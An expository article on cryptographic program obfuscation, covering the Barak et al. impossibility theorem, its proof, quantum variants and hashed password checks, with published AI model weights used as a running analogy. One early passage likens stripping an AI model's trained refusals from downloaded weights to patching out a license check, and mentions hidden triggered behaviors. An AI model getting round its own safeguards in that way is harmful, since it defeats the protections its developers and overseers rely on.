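# Impossibility results for program obfuscation and what they mean for protected code and model weights

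## What an obfuscator is supposed to hide

Program obfuscation rewrites a computer program into a form that still runs correctly but that nobody can usefully read. Programmers have done this for decades, by hand and with commercial tools, to slow down people who take software apart. Cryptographers want a stronger guarantee. They want a procedure, called an obfuscator, that turns a program into another one that computes the same function, is not much larger or slower, and provably hides its inner workings. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001) defined this goal precisely in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* and proved that no obfuscator can meet it for every program.

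Most computer security protects the owner of a machine from outsiders, but software protection defends a program against the owner of the machine it runs on. In InformIT's *What Is Surreptitious Software?* a developer named Doris sells a program to a customer named Axel, and the program contains something that Axel would profit from extracting or altering. Because Axel controls the computer, he can disassemble the program, run it under a debugger and change any instruction he likes. Encryption alone would not protect the program, because Axel's machine has to execute it, and the instructions and any secret they contain are then unencrypted in his memory. A company that publishes the weights of an AI model (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its behavior) is in Doris's position, and anyone who downloads them is in Axel's.

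### Four things an owner may want to protect

Sometimes Doris only needs to hide a secret value. Collberg, Myles and Huntwork (2003) point out in *Sandmark: A Tool for Software Protection Research* that a player for copy-protected films has to contain a decryption key, and that a user who extracts the key can watch everything without paying. The key is a short string of bits, and everything else in the player could be public.

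A method is harder to define, since it is the whole way a program arrives at its answers. *Cryptographic obfuscation and 'unhackable' software* (2014), a post on a cryptographic engineering blog, gives the example of stock traders who want a proprietary trading algorithm to run on customers' machines or a rented server without anyone learning how it works. A program can contain both a secret value and a method, and its owner may care about protecting only one of them. *Positive Results and Techniques for Obfuscation* (Lynn, Prabhakaran and Sahai, 2004) describes a program that sorts its input and then signs the result with a secret key. An obfuscator for the family of all such programs, one for each key, has to hide the key but may leave the sorting algorithm visible, because every program in the family sorts in the same way.

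A dormant behavior is something a program does only on an input that few people know. Software sellers have used dormant behaviors to mark their programs. In a scheme by Christian Collberg and Clark Thomborson, a secret sequence of inputs makes the program build a particular data structure in memory, which the seller can use to show where a pirated copy came from. A saboteur could use the same design to make a program do something harmful when it receives a secret input.

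The last case is a restriction that the owner places on what the program will do for the person running it. Examples are a license check that stops the program after thirty days and an AI model's trained refusal to help with a dangerous request. Secrecy may hardly matter here, because Axel already knows that the license check exists and wants to remove it. As Collberg and colleagues describe, he would use a debugger to find the code that reads the registration number, trace where the program uses that number, and edit out the test. He can then write a script that does the same for people who understand none of it. *Watermarking, Tamper-Proofing, and Obfuscation* (2000), an early survey, treats reverse engineering and tampering as separate attacks with separate defenses. Obfuscation defends against reverse engineering, while tamper-proofing adds code that makes a modified program stop working.

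### Programs, attackers and small probabilities

To define obfuscation precisely, cryptographers first simplify the program to a circuit, a fixed network of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes inputs of one fixed length. The size of a circuit $C$, written $|C|$, is roughly its number of gates.

The attacker is also an algorithm. It may make random choices, but it must be efficient, meaning that it runs in polynomial time: its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Trying every $n$-bit key takes $2^n$ steps, so it is not efficient. A probability is negligible if, as $n$ grows, it eventually drops below $1/n^c$ for every fixed $c$. For example, $2^{-n}$ is negligible, but $1/n^{10}$ is not. Negligible is defined this way because an efficient attacker can repeat an attack only polynomially many times, and a negligible chance of success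 stays negligible over that many attempts.

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert. Diffie and Hellman (1976) explained the idea with computer logins in *New Directions in Cryptography*, the paper that proposed public-key cryptography. The computer stores $f(PW)$ instead of the password $PW$. At each login, it applies $f$ to whatever the user typed and compares the result with the stored value. A thief who steals the file gets $f(PW)$ but cannot feasibly recover $PW$ from it. Diffie and Hellman had in mind a function that takes about a million instructions to compute and $10^{30}$ or more to invert. Under the modern definition, given in Zhandry's *Notes for Lecture 2* (2016), an efficient attacker who receives $f(x)$ for a random $x$ has only a negligible chance of finding any input that $f$ maps to the same value.

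A pseudorandom function has a secret key built in. Without the key, an efficient attacker who chooses inputs and sees the outputs cannot tell the function from one whose outputs were chosen at random. Cryptographers know how to build a pseudorandom function from any one-way function.

An attacker may have oracle access or white-box access to a program. Oracle access, also called black-box access, means the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, as a customer does with a web service. White-box access means holding the full code or weights and being able to read, run and change them at will. Chow, Eisen and colleagues, in *A White-Box DES Implementation for DRM Applications*, note that someone with white-box access to an encryption program can trace its execution, examine keys in memory, and halt it partway to alter an intermediate result. They were trying to hide a key under those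 conditions, but conceded that an attacker can always use the program itself to decrypt without finding the key. They thought that forcing the attacker to rely on the program was often still worth something to a seller.

### The virtual black-box definition

What Barak and colleagues did was to compare the two kinds of access. An obfuscator $O$ takes a circuit $C$ and produces a new circuit $O(C)$. It is a virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscator if it meets three conditions:

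1. *Functionality.* For every circuit $C$, the circuit $O(C)$ computes the same function as $C$.
2. *Polynomial slowdown.* There is a polynomial $p$ such that $|O(C)| \le p(|C|)$ for every $C$.
3. *Virtual black box.* For every efficient attacker $A$ there are an efficient algorithm $S$, the simulator, and a negligible function $\alpha$ such that for every circuit $C$

$$\bigl|\Pr[A(O(C))=1]-\Pr[S^{C}(1^{|C|})=1]\bigr|\le \alpha(|C|).$$

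$A$ receives the obfuscated code, can analyze it in any way, and outputs a single bit. The simulator $S$ never sees any code and can only query $C$ as an oracle, which is what the superscript $C$ means. It also receives $1^{|C|}$, a string of $|C|$ ones that by convention gives it the circuit's size and allows it a matching amount of time. The definition requires $S$ to output 1 almost exactly as often as $A$ does.

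Suppose $A$'s bit is its guess at whether an embedded key begins with a 1, and the guess is right 99% of the time. Then $S$, which sees only the program's answers, is also right about 99% of the time, so the bit could be learned without the code. The simulator may depend on the attacker but must work for every circuit $C$, because a simulator chosen for one circuit could have the secret written into it. The guarantee is that such a simulator exists, and nobody needs to run it in practice.

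*Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* (Barak, 2016), a survey for general readers, uses a credit card number to illustrate the limits of what an obfuscator is supposed to hide. If a program prints the number when someone enters 0, no obfuscator can conceal it, because anyone can enter 0. If the number appears only in a comment, which has no effect on what the program does, the obfuscated version must not reveal it.

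Without the limit on size, an obfuscator could handle any circuit by listing every input next to its output. Such a table gives the function without revealing how the original circuit computed it. For inputs of $n$ bits, the table has $2^n$ rows, which is over a billion at $n=30$ and more than $10^{19}$ at $n=64$. A polynomial limit is still very loose in practice. If $p$ is cubic, a circuit of a million gates may grow to $10^{18}$. *On Secure and Usable Program Obfuscation* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) criticizes the condition for this looseness. It also observes that cryptographers obfuscate circuits and similar abstract models, whereas software engineers have to deal with real code, including function calls.

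### Why a single bit

The definition restricts the attacker to one bit of output, although a real attacker would rather have the whole key. Barak and colleagues considered versions that allow any output, but these fail because the attacker can return the obfuscated program it was given. The simulator must then produce a working program too, and it often cannot do so from queries alone. If $C$ computes a pseudorandom function, the simulator has seen only polynomially many outputs and cannot distinguish the others from random.

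*Program Obfuscation*, a set of lecture notes, proves the same point without pseudorandom functions. The proof compares a program that outputs 1 on a single secret input $x$ and 0 everywhere else with a program of equal length that always outputs 0. The simulator can make only a limited number of queries, so it will almost certainly miss $x$ and behave the same way in both cases. But the two obfuscated programs are easy to tell apart by running them on $x$.

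A buyer's ability to output a working copy of the program has little to do with leaks, since the buyer paid for a working program. An attacker limited to one bit of output cannot copy the program out and can only answer a yes-or-no question about it. The University of Toronto's *Lecture 9* states the condition this way, requiring that the attacker's chance of correctly computing a property of the program be within a negligible amount of the simulator's.

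This definition still covers whole keys. If some attacker could always extract a 128-bit key from the code, then 128 attackers could each report one bit of it. Each of them would have a simulator, and together the simulators would recover the key from queries. A key that queries do not expose is therefore safe from any such attacker. Barak and colleagues chose the weakest version they could formulate because they wanted to prove an impossibility, and a proof that rules out the weakest requirement also rules out the stronger ones.

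### Functions that queries give away

For some programs even a perfect black box is no protection. Take a shipping calculator that multiplies each of $n$ measurements by a secret rate and adds a secret fixed fee:

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=a_1x_1+\dots+a_nx_n+b.$$

A customer enters all zeros and gets $b$. He then sets $x_1$ to 1, leaves the rest at zero, and gets $a_1+b$, from which he subtracts $b$ to find $a_1$. Repeating this for each measurement gives him every rate after $n+1$ queries in total. If there are a hundred secret rates, he needs 101 queries to learn them all and can then write his own calculator.

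A function that someone can reconstruct in this way, from a feasible number of queries, is learnable. Learnable functions are the easiest to obfuscate. As Barak and colleagues noted, one can run the learning procedure and publish the program it produces, which satisfies even the strongest definitions because the program contains only what the queries would have revealed anyway. The owner of the shipping calculator would have a valid VBB obfuscator, but the rates would not be secret. Obfuscation can therefore protect secrets only if the function is hard to learn. Lynn and colleagues classed individual logic gates as learnable, along with circuits made of one layer of threshold gates, each of which compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a cutoff.

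This also determines how much VBB obfuscation would help with each of the four goals. A key would be safe as long as the program's outputs do not reveal it. The traders' algorithm would be unreadable, but a competitor could still query it and imitate its trades, and could reconstruct the rule behind them if it is simple enough. A dormant behavior would stay well hidden if its trigger is one random input among $2^k$, because an efficient attacker has almost no chance of finding that input by querying, and the code would give no further help. Barak and colleagues mention a similar form of watermarking, in which the owner changes a program's output on one random input and uses an obfuscator to hide the change.

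Restrictions are the least obvious case. The definition lets the attacker do anything with the code, including delete instructions, so tampering with a VBB-obfuscated program would yield no information that queries could not. A restriction would therefore hold only if queries alone could not get around it. Barak imagines going on vacation and leaving a colleague a program that contains his email decryption key but decrypts only messages about one urgent project. With VBB obfuscation, the colleague could not read the other messages, because no query produces them. But VBB obfuscation would not protect a thirty-day trial that takes the date from the computer's clock. Axel sets the clock, so the date is an input like any other, and he can defeat the check with oracle access alone.

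### The hoped-for applications

The idea of a provable obfuscator is as old as public-key cryptography. Diffie and Hellman wanted an enciphering procedure that could be made public without anybody being able to work out the secret deciphering procedure from it. One of their suggestions was to exploit the difficulty of understanding someone else's machine-language program. The enciphering procedure would be written in such a language, made confusing with unneeded variables and statements, and then published. They wrote that this essentially required a "one-way compiler," which turns a readable program into an incomprehensible one and which nobody can run in reverse. They added that the enciphering procedure must be too complicated to identify from pairs of inputs and outputs, which is the condition that the function not be learnable, stated twenty-five years before the formal definition of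 obfuscation.

The lecture notes in *Program Obfuscation* restate the suggestion as a theorem that an ideal obfuscator can turn secret-key encryption into public-key encryption. The receiver takes an ordinary scheme, in which sender and receiver share a secret key, and writes a program that contains the key and encrypts any message it receives. A pseudorandom function supplies the random bits that encryption needs. The receiver then obfuscates the program and publishes it as the public key, so anyone can encrypt. The program only lets an attacker see encryptions of messages he chooses, and good secret-key schemes already withstand that.

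Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on data it cannot read, would follow almost as directly. Ronald Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos proposed it in 1978. With an obfuscator, one would write a small program that contains the key, decrypts two ciphertexts, adds the contents and encrypts the sum, and then a second program that multiplies. Publish both in obfuscated form, and a server can chain them together into any calculation. (Craig Gentry found the first plausible construction in 2009, by other means.)

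Barak and colleagues also suggested that the owner of a fast algorithm for factoring large numbers might sell a program that uses it for a narrower task without revealing the algorithm. An obfuscated pseudorandom function might replace the "random oracle," a perfectly random public function that many security proofs assume but nobody can build. Barak later suggested obfuscating software patches so that they fix a flaw without revealing it. Normally, attackers can learn from a patch where the flaw was and exploit it against anyone who has not yet installed the fix.

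## The 2001 programs that no obfuscator can protect

The virtual black-box definition has to hold for every circuit, so a single family of programs that violates it is enough to rule out a general obfuscator. Barak and colleagues constructed such a family. Their proof starts from the fact that someone who holds a program's code can both run it and give it to another program as input, as people do with compilers and virus scanners. Someone with oracle access has only a list of inputs and outputs, and if the function is hard to learn, they cannot produce any code that computes it. Obfuscation does not remove this difference, because the obfuscated code still computes the right function and another program can still run it.

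### Two programs and a one-line attack

Pick two random strings $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of $k$ bits each. The program $C$ contains both and releases $\beta$ only to someone who already knows $\alpha$:

$$C_{\alpha,\beta}(x)=\begin{cases}\beta & \text{if } x=\alpha\\ 0^k & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $0^k$ is a string of $k$ zeros. It works like a password check that prints a second password. Its companion $D$ takes a program $P$ as input, runs it on $\alpha$ and checks the result:

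$$D_{\alpha,\beta}(P)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } P(\alpha)=\beta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose Doris obfuscates both programs and sells them to Axel, who runs the obfuscated $D$ on the obfuscated $C$. Since an obfuscator has to preserve what a program computes, the obfuscated $C$ still turns $\alpha$ into $\beta$ and the obfuscated $D$ still tests for that, so Axel gets a 1. He can do this without learning $\alpha$ or $\beta$ or understanding any of the code.

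Axel succeeds every time with one run, but a simulator has only oracle access to the same two programs. It can get a nonzero output from $C$ only by querying $\alpha$, and a 1 from $D$ only by submitting a program that maps $\alpha$ to $\beta$. With $k=128$, each query has a $2^{-128}$ chance of succeeding. If the simulator makes $2^{60}$ queries, which would take about 36 years at a billion per second, its chance of ever seeing a nonzero answer is about $2^{60}\times 2^{-128}=2^{-68}$, or one in $3\times10^{20}$.

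That is not yet a contradiction. Axel's output is always 1, and a simulator could match it by printing 1 without asking anything. So Barak and colleagues added a third program, $Z$, which outputs $0^k$ on every input, and considered what happens when Doris hands over $Z$ in place of $C$. Axel's attack now returns 0, unless $\beta$ happens to consist entirely of zeros:

$$\Pr[A(O(C),O(D))=1]=1,\qquad \Pr[A(O(Z),O(D))=1]=2^{-k}.$$

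A valid simulator would have to match the adversary, printing 1 almost always when its oracle is $C$ and almost never when its oracle is $Z$. But it can tell $C$ from $Z$ only by making one of the lucky queries, so its probabilities of printing 1 in the two cases differ by at most about $2^{-68}$, and no simulator can satisfy the definition.

In its retelling, *Cryptographic obfuscation and ‘unhackable’ software* has $D$ print a secret bit where the original prints 1. This makes the leak easier to see, because Axel obtains the bit, while someone with oracle access can only guess it.

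The limit on slowdown matters here too. $D$ runs whatever program it receives, and some programs never stop, so $D$ must cut off the run after a fixed number of steps. If an obfuscator could make $C$ arbitrarily slow, the cutoff might always come before $C$ finished. Because the obfuscated $C$ can be only polynomially slower than the original, Doris can set a cutoff in advance that always gives $C$ enough time to finish.

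### Joining the two programs

The virtual black-box definition concerns one program at a time, so the proof has to combine $C$ and $D$ into a single program $F$, which takes an extra input bit $b$. $F$ behaves as $C$ when $b=0$ and as $D$ when $b=1$. Oracle access to $F$ is equivalent to oracle access to both $C$ and $D$. Axel, who holds the obfuscated $F$, makes two copies, fixes $b$ to 0 in the first and to 1 in the second, and runs the second copy with the first as its input.

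This completes the proof for programs that accept inputs of any length. Barak and colleagues state it for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of such programs. The attack does not carry over directly to circuits, because a circuit has a fixed number of input wires.

Suppose $D$ accepts program descriptions of up to a million bits. A circuit that reads a million bits needs about a million gates, and $F$ contains $D$, so $F$ is at least that large. Axel's copy with $b$ fixed to 0 computes only the small function $C$, but it is still the whole obfuscated circuit, so its description is longer than a million bits and does not fit into $D$. Raising the limit to ten million bits does not help, because $D$ and $F$ grow with it. In the original $F$, Axel could delete the half that does nothing when $b=0$, but after obfuscation he may have no way to find that half.

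The difficulty does not arise with two separate programs. The size of the obfuscated $C$ does not depend on $D$, so Doris can build $D$ with enough input wires for it.

### Feeding in a circuit one gate at a time

To get around this, Barak and colleagues redesigned $D$ so that it never has to read a whole circuit. The new $D$ contains $\alpha$, $\beta$ and an encryption key $K$, and it performs three operations:

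1. Given a position $i$, it returns an encryption of the $i$-th bit of $\alpha$.
2. Given two encrypted bits and the name of a logical operation, such as AND, it decrypts the bits, applies the operation and returns an encryption of the result.
3. Given $k$ encrypted bits, it decrypts them and, if they spell out $\beta$, outputs $\alpha$.

The encryption can be as simple as choosing a random string $r$ for each bit $m$ and outputting the pair $(r,\ f_K(r)\oplus m)$, where $f_K$ is a pseudorandom function with a one-bit output and $\oplus$ flips $m$ whenever $f_K(r)$ is 1. Because $r$ is new each time, two encryptions of the same bit look unrelated.

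Axel first collects encryptions of all 128 bits of $\alpha$. He writes them on the input wires of his obfuscated copy of $C$ and works through the circuit gate by gate. For an AND gate whose input wires carry the ciphertexts $c$ and $d$, he submits $(c,d,\text{AND})$ to the second operation and writes the answer on the gate's output wire. After the last gate, the output wires carry an encryption of $C(\alpha)$, which is $\beta$. Axel cannot read it, but he can submit it to the third operation, which gives him $\alpha$. If the obfuscator has expanded the circuit to ten million gates, he makes ten million short queries. This solves the size problem, because a larger circuit requires more queries but not longer ones.

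Finally, he runs his copy of $C$ on the string he has obtained and prints 1 unless the result is all zeros. With the real $C$, he prints 1 unless $\beta$ is all zeros, which has probability $2^{-128}$. With $Z$ in its place, he always prints 0.

The simulator can use the same three operations, and it too can collect the encrypted bits of $\alpha$. But its oracle for $C$ takes and returns only ordinary 128-bit strings. The oracle doesn't reveal the gates of $C$, so the simulator cannot work through them to turn an encryption of $\alpha$ into an encryption of $\beta$.

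The proof must still show that the three operations do not reveal $\alpha$. The second looks risky because it decrypts whatever anyone submits. The proof replaces its answers, one after another, with encryptions of 0. Nobody without $K$ can distinguish an encryption of 0 from an encryption of 1, so no replacement noticeably changes how an efficient simulator behaves. The proof then replaces the encrypted bits of $\alpha$ in the same way. After that, nothing the simulator sees depends on $\alpha$, so it can do no better than guess $\alpha$ at random. The third operation does not help it either, since $\beta$ is random and unrelated to anything else the simulator has seen.

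(One detail needs care. These circuits are deterministic, while encryption needs fresh random strings. $D$ therefore computes its random strings by applying a second pseudorandom function to the query.)

The construction needs pseudorandom functions, so it assumes that one-way functions exist. Barak and colleagues showed that ruling out efficient obfuscators doesn't require this assumption. Suppose an efficient obfuscator exists and is applied to a program that outputs a secret bit $b$ on a secret input $\alpha$ and 0 everywhere else. The virtual black-box guarantee means that nobody who sees the result can guess $b$ noticeably better than by tossing a coin. But the obfuscated program determines $b$, so anyone who could recover the obfuscator's inputs from it would learn $b$. The obfuscator is therefore easy to run and hard to invert, which makes it a one-way function. One-way functions are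 enough to build the programs that defeat it, so no such obfuscator exists.

### Recovering the whole source

In their 2001 conference paper, Barak and colleagues stated the theorem in terms of one hidden bit that anyone can compute from the code and nobody can guess from queries. The full version of July 2010 describes a much larger leak. It defines an *unobfuscatable circuit ensemble*, a family of circuits that someone can generate efficiently at random and that satisfies two further conditions:

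- *Unlearnability.* There is a string $\pi(C)$, easy to compute from the source of $C$, that no efficient algorithm with oracle access to a random $C$ can distinguish from a random string.
- *Reverse-engineerability.* There is one efficient algorithm $A$ such that $A(C')=C$ for every circuit $C$ in the family and every circuit $C'$ that computes the same function as $C$.

To build the ensemble, Barak and colleagues added a third part to the merged program. On input $\alpha$, this part outputs the complete description of $D$ and a random string $\gamma$, and on every other input it outputs zeros. The string $\pi(C)$ is $\gamma$. Axel uses the gate-by-gate attack to find $\alpha$. He then runs the first part on $\alpha$ to get $\beta$, and the new part on $\alpha$ to get $D$ and $\gamma$. With $\alpha$, $\beta$, $D$ and $\gamma$, he can write out Doris's original circuit exactly. This takes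 roughly the square of the obfuscated program's running time. Someone with only oracle access cannot distinguish $\gamma$ from noise.

A vendor also can't make the weaker guarantee, which requires no simulator, that nobody can reconstruct the source code of a program that is hard to learn from its outputs. For this family, the source code can always be reconstructed, so Doris, from the opening section, loses both her secret values and her method.

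The theorem also rules out one version of a conjecture modeled on Rice's theorem, the classical result that no algorithm can decide from a program's text any nontrivial question about what the program computes. The conjecture is that anything an efficient algorithm can learn about a function from a circuit, it can also learn by running the circuit. Barak and colleagues formulated two versions. Their ensemble refutes the broader one, in which the algorithm has to answer correctly only for circuits from an agreed collection. They left the narrower one open.

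### Weaker obfuscators and simpler programs

The attack works however the obfuscator produced the circuit, as long as the circuit computes the right function and is not too large. The theorem therefore also covers obfuscators with unlimited computing time, but in that case it has to assume that one-way functions exist, because the argument that removed this assumption needs an efficient obfuscator. The theorem also covers obfuscators that only have to succeed on a non-negligible fraction of the family.

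An obfuscator is harder to rule out if the programs it produces may sometimes give wrong answers. Barak and colleagues required that, for each input $x$, the obfuscated program be right with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ over the obfuscator's random choices. They insisted on every input because agreement on most inputs would be too weak a requirement. For example, a program that verifies digital signatures rejects nearly all inputs, so a useless program that rejects everything would agree with it on almost all of them.

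Under this looser requirement, the gate-by-gate attack can fail. Axel's queries depend on how the obfuscated $C$ is wired. An obfuscator could choose the wiring at random from an enormous number of possibilities, work out which queries Axel will make for that wiring, and make the answer to one of them wrong. Any particular input would rarely get a wrong answer, but Axel would always get at least one.

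Letting Axel randomize his queries fixes this. He adds a random string to each query, and $D$ uses it to make the answer a fresh random encryption of the correct bit. Apart from this randomness, a query depends only on two bits and one of 16 logical operations. That makes 64 combinations, so the chance of a wrong answer is at most $64\varepsilon$ per query. Over the whole attack, the chance of failure is at most $\varepsilon$ times a polynomial in $k$. One-way functions are again enough, because they yield a special pseudorandom function that lets the caller randomize the encryption without controlling it.

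This left open the case of an obfuscated program that is right only on most randomly chosen inputs. Bitansky and Paneth (2012), in *On the Impossibility of Approximate Obfuscation and Applications to Resettable Cryptography*, showed that this is also impossible for some functions, assuming trapdoor permutations, which are one-way functions that shuffle their inputs and can be inverted with a secret. According to Canetti, Kalai and Paneth (2015), in *On Obfuscation with Random Oracles*, anyone holding a program that agrees with one of the functions from the 2012 paper on a fraction $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ of inputs can recover that function's entire key. Agreement on less than half the inputs would not determine which function the program is supposed to compute.

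Canetti and colleagues then used these functions to rule out obfuscators that rely on a random oracle, an idealized public random function. They run the obfuscated program on many random test inputs, record its oracle queries and write the answers into the program. If a later run makes a new query, the program uses a random answer. The resulting program no longer needs an oracle and is correct on most inputs, so the attack of Bitansky and Paneth applies. This theorem also assumes trapdoor permutations. Canetti and colleagues point out that virtual black-box obfuscation is possible, by contrast, in settings where a program has no short description that anyone could pass to another program, for instance because part of the computation takes place inside impenetrable hardware.

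Barak and colleagues showed that even some simple programs cannot be obfuscated. Their counterexample exists in $\mathrm{TC}^0$, a quite restricted class of circuits that are made of threshold gates and whose depth stays constant as the input grows. The proof uses a pseudorandom function in $\mathrm{TC}^0$ built by Moni Naor and Omer Reingold, so it relies on their assumption that factoring Blum integers, which are certain products of two primes, is hard. In general the counterexample is about as complex as a pseudorandom function, so a class of circuits too weak to contain it is also too weak for much of cryptography.

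### Cryptographic schemes that leak their keys

Barak and colleagues built secure cryptographic schemes whose keys can be recovered by anyone who holds a program for them. Because such schemes exist, replacing virtual black-box with a new definition of obfuscation cannot save all the uses listed in the opening section.

Their signature scheme shows how. Start with any secure scheme that signs a message $m$ as $S_{SK}(m)$ with a secret key $SK$. Add a random circuit $C$ from the unobfuscatable ensemble to the key, and sign like this:

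$$S'(m)=\bigl(S_{SK}(m),\ C(m),\ SK\oplus\pi(C)\bigr).$$

The verifier checks only the first component of a signature. A forger who only sees signatures has oracle access to $C$, so $\pi(C)$ looks random to him and masks the key $SK$. But if Doris gives Axel an obfuscated program that signs messages, he can extract a circuit that computes $C$, rebuild the source of $C$, calculate $\pi(C)$ and unmask $SK$. He can do this with any program that produces these signatures.

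Similar constructions give secret-key encryption schemes, message authentication codes and pseudorandom functions with the same defect, assuming only that secure schemes of each kind exist. No obfuscator can therefore turn the encryption program of every secure secret-key scheme into a safe public key, which means Diffie and Hellman's "one-way compiler" cannot work universally. This does not rule out success with particular schemes. Every public-key system already has an encryption program that is safe to publish, which is what the compiler was supposed to produce.

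If one-way functions exist, the ensemble also rules out one kind of watermark. Suppose a seller marks copies of a program without changing what it computes, and wants removing the mark to be as hard as writing a new program from queries alone. Given a marked copy of a program in the ensemble, Axel rebuilds the original source, which never had a mark.

### Obfuscating into a quantum state

These results concern obfuscators that produce ordinary code. Doris might instead ship a quantum state with public instructions for using it to run her program. Measuring a quantum state can disturb it, and nobody can copy an unknown one, so it seemed possible that such a state would let Axel compute the function without revealing anything else.

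*On Quantum Obfuscation* (Alagic and Fefferman, 2016) extended part of the 2001 proof to quantum obfuscators. It used a pair of quantum circuits as a counterexample to rule out obfuscation when the attacker obtains two outputs of the obfuscator. *Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits* (Alagic, Brakerski and colleagues, 2020) identified two obstacles to extending the proof further. Axel would have to evaluate quantum gates under encryption, which the 2001 gadget cannot do. He would also have to use the program many times, and the first use may destroy a program stored as a quantum state.

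Alagic and colleagues overcame both, assuming that learning with errors (LWE) is hard for quantum computers. LWE is the problem of recovering a secret list of numbers from linear equations that contain small random errors. By 2020 cryptographers had used it to build encryption that lets anyone run quantum computations on encrypted data. Axel can do the encrypted evaluation himself, so the counterexample no longer needs an operation that evaluates gates for him.

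Axel can reuse the state because the hidden program is classical and deterministic. Each answer is practically certain, so he can copy it without disturbing the state, then run the computation backwards to restore the state. The exception is the encrypted evaluation, which may produce a mixture of many different ciphertexts for the same answer. Reading one of them can permanently ruin the state, so Axel does this step last. Before he starts, he gets from the program a small separate test that checks whether a given ciphertext decrypts to $\beta$. Doris has to obfuscate this test so that it doesn't reveal the decryption key. The proof that general obfuscation is impossible therefore relies on obfuscating one narrow kind of program, which a known method can do under a variant of the LWE assumption.

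The theorem covers inefficient obfuscators and still holds with small constant error rates. At about the same time, Prabhanjan Ananth and Rolando La Placa derived the same conclusion from the impossibility of general quantum copy protection, using one further assumption about the encryption scheme. Alagic and colleagues left open whether quantum states can hide any class of programs that classical code cannot.

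### The objection that the counterexample is contrived

The 2001 counterexample is a program that encrypts its own password, evaluates logic gates on request and then reveals the password to anyone who passes a test. Nobody sells a program like this. Barak and colleagues themselves called the counterexample "somewhat contrived", and Alagic and colleagues used the same words for both the 2001 family and their own. In *crypto question*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, Daw (2002) quoted a warning that the result "doesn't necessarily apply to the kinds of programs we want to obfuscate in practice".

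The warning is logically correct, but no tool can provide virtual black-box security for every program, because that includes the contrived ones. There is also no obvious way to exclude them. The counterexample is in $\mathrm{TC}^0$, so a limit on computing power strict enough to exclude it would also exclude pseudorandom functions. Barak and colleagues thought that restricting a program's form or function might work better.

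The parts of the counterexample are also less strange than the whole. $C$ is a password check with a longer output. The operation that decrypts two bits, combines them and encrypts the result is the kind of program that would have given homomorphic encryption if Doris could obfuscate and publish it. The problem comes from combining parts that share a secret. Someone could do that by accident, for instance by releasing two products that use the same key, even if each product might be safe to publish alone.

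*Cryptographic obfuscation and 'unhackable' software* answers the objection by saying that many other useful programs cannot be obfuscated either. The 2001 proofs do not support so broad a claim. Their signature scheme leaks its key because its designers attached a masked copy of the key to every signature, and the argument does not apply to signature schemes in ordinary use. In *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input*, Goldwasser and Kalai argue that most programs of interest are unlikely to be obfuscatable, but they assume an attacker who already has extra information about the program.

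Bitansky and Paneth used unobfuscatable functions to build zero-knowledge protocols, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything more. Proving such a protocol safe often requires a secret that someone with the other party's code can extract but someone who only exchanges messages with that party cannot, and an unobfuscatable function provides one.

### What the theorem rules out

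The theorem rules out a general-purpose virtual black-box obfuscator. Hofheinz, Malone-Lee and Stam, in *Obfuscation for Cryptographic Purposes*, describe the result as showing that there are contrived sets of functions for which no single obfuscation algorithm can work. The result concerns sets of functions because a simulator chosen for a single program could have that program's secret written into it. Asking whether a program can be hidden therefore only makes sense for a family of programs that differ in their secrets, such as all password checks with a random password.

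The theorem does not rule out hiding any particular useful family of programs. Under suitable assumptions, for example, cryptographers can hide password checks. It also does not rule out every weaker guarantee. In his 2016 survey, Barak called virtual black-box security arguably the most natural notion of security for an obfuscator, but not the only one.

The 2001 paper draws a stronger lesson than its theorem requires. It calls the virtual black-box paradigm "for general-purpose obfuscators" "inherently flawed" and says that any positive result must either abandon it or accommodate these functions. It also cautions that the work "does not mean that there is no method" of making programs unintelligible in some precise sense, which could still help protect software. The theorem still stands, and *Endogenous Interpretation* (2026) cites it as showing that virtual black-box obfuscation is impossible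 in general. The traders who want to hide their algorithm would need a separate security argument for that kind of algorithm, and the 2001 proof gives no reason to think that such an argument is impossible.

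## Password checks, which can be hidden

One half of the 2001 counterexample is a password check, and password checks on their own were among the first useful programs that cryptographers managed to obfuscate with a proof. A check that contains a secret string $\alpha$ computes a point function, which gives a special output on one secret input and a default output on all others:

$$P_\alpha(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x=\alpha\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

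### The stored hash

The login computer that Diffie and Hellman described stores $f(PW)$ instead of the password, which already makes it nearly an obfuscated point function. Lynn and colleagues proved that it is one if $f$ is a random oracle $R$, the idealized public random function of the earlier sections. Their obfuscated program stores $r=R(\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the correct password, and outputs 1 on input $x$ if $R(x)=r$. If passwords have $k$ bits and $R$ produces $2k$ bits, each of the $2^k-1$ wrong passwords matches $r$ with probability $2^{-2k}$, so the chance that the program accepts even one of them is below $2^{-k}$.

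For security, a simulator that can only query $P_\alpha$ has to do as well as an attacker who holds $r$. The simulator runs a copy of the attacker, giving it a random string as $r$. In this model, the attacker can hash a guess $q$ only by asking for $R(q)$. When it does, the simulator queries $P_\alpha$ on $q$ and returns $r$ if the answer is 1, meaning $q$ is the password, or a fresh random string if the answer is 0. The attacker sees exactly what it would have seen with the real program, so the two probabilities in the virtual black-box definition are equal.

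The simulator must choose the values of $R$ as it runs, which is impossible with a real hash function such as SHA-256, whose code is public and fixed. The proof covers only attackers who treat the hash function as a black box. Programmers who use SHA-256 are trusting that no attacker can do better by studying its internals.

A plain hash also lets Axel see when two of Doris's published programs contain the same password, because both store the same $r$. With oracle access alone, he could tell only by guessing the password. Doris can prevent this leak by picking a random string for each program, called a salt, storing it in the clear, and hashing it together with the password. Canetti pointed out in *Towards Realizing Random Oracles* (1997) that the BSD Unix password file already worked this way.

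### Replacing the random oracle

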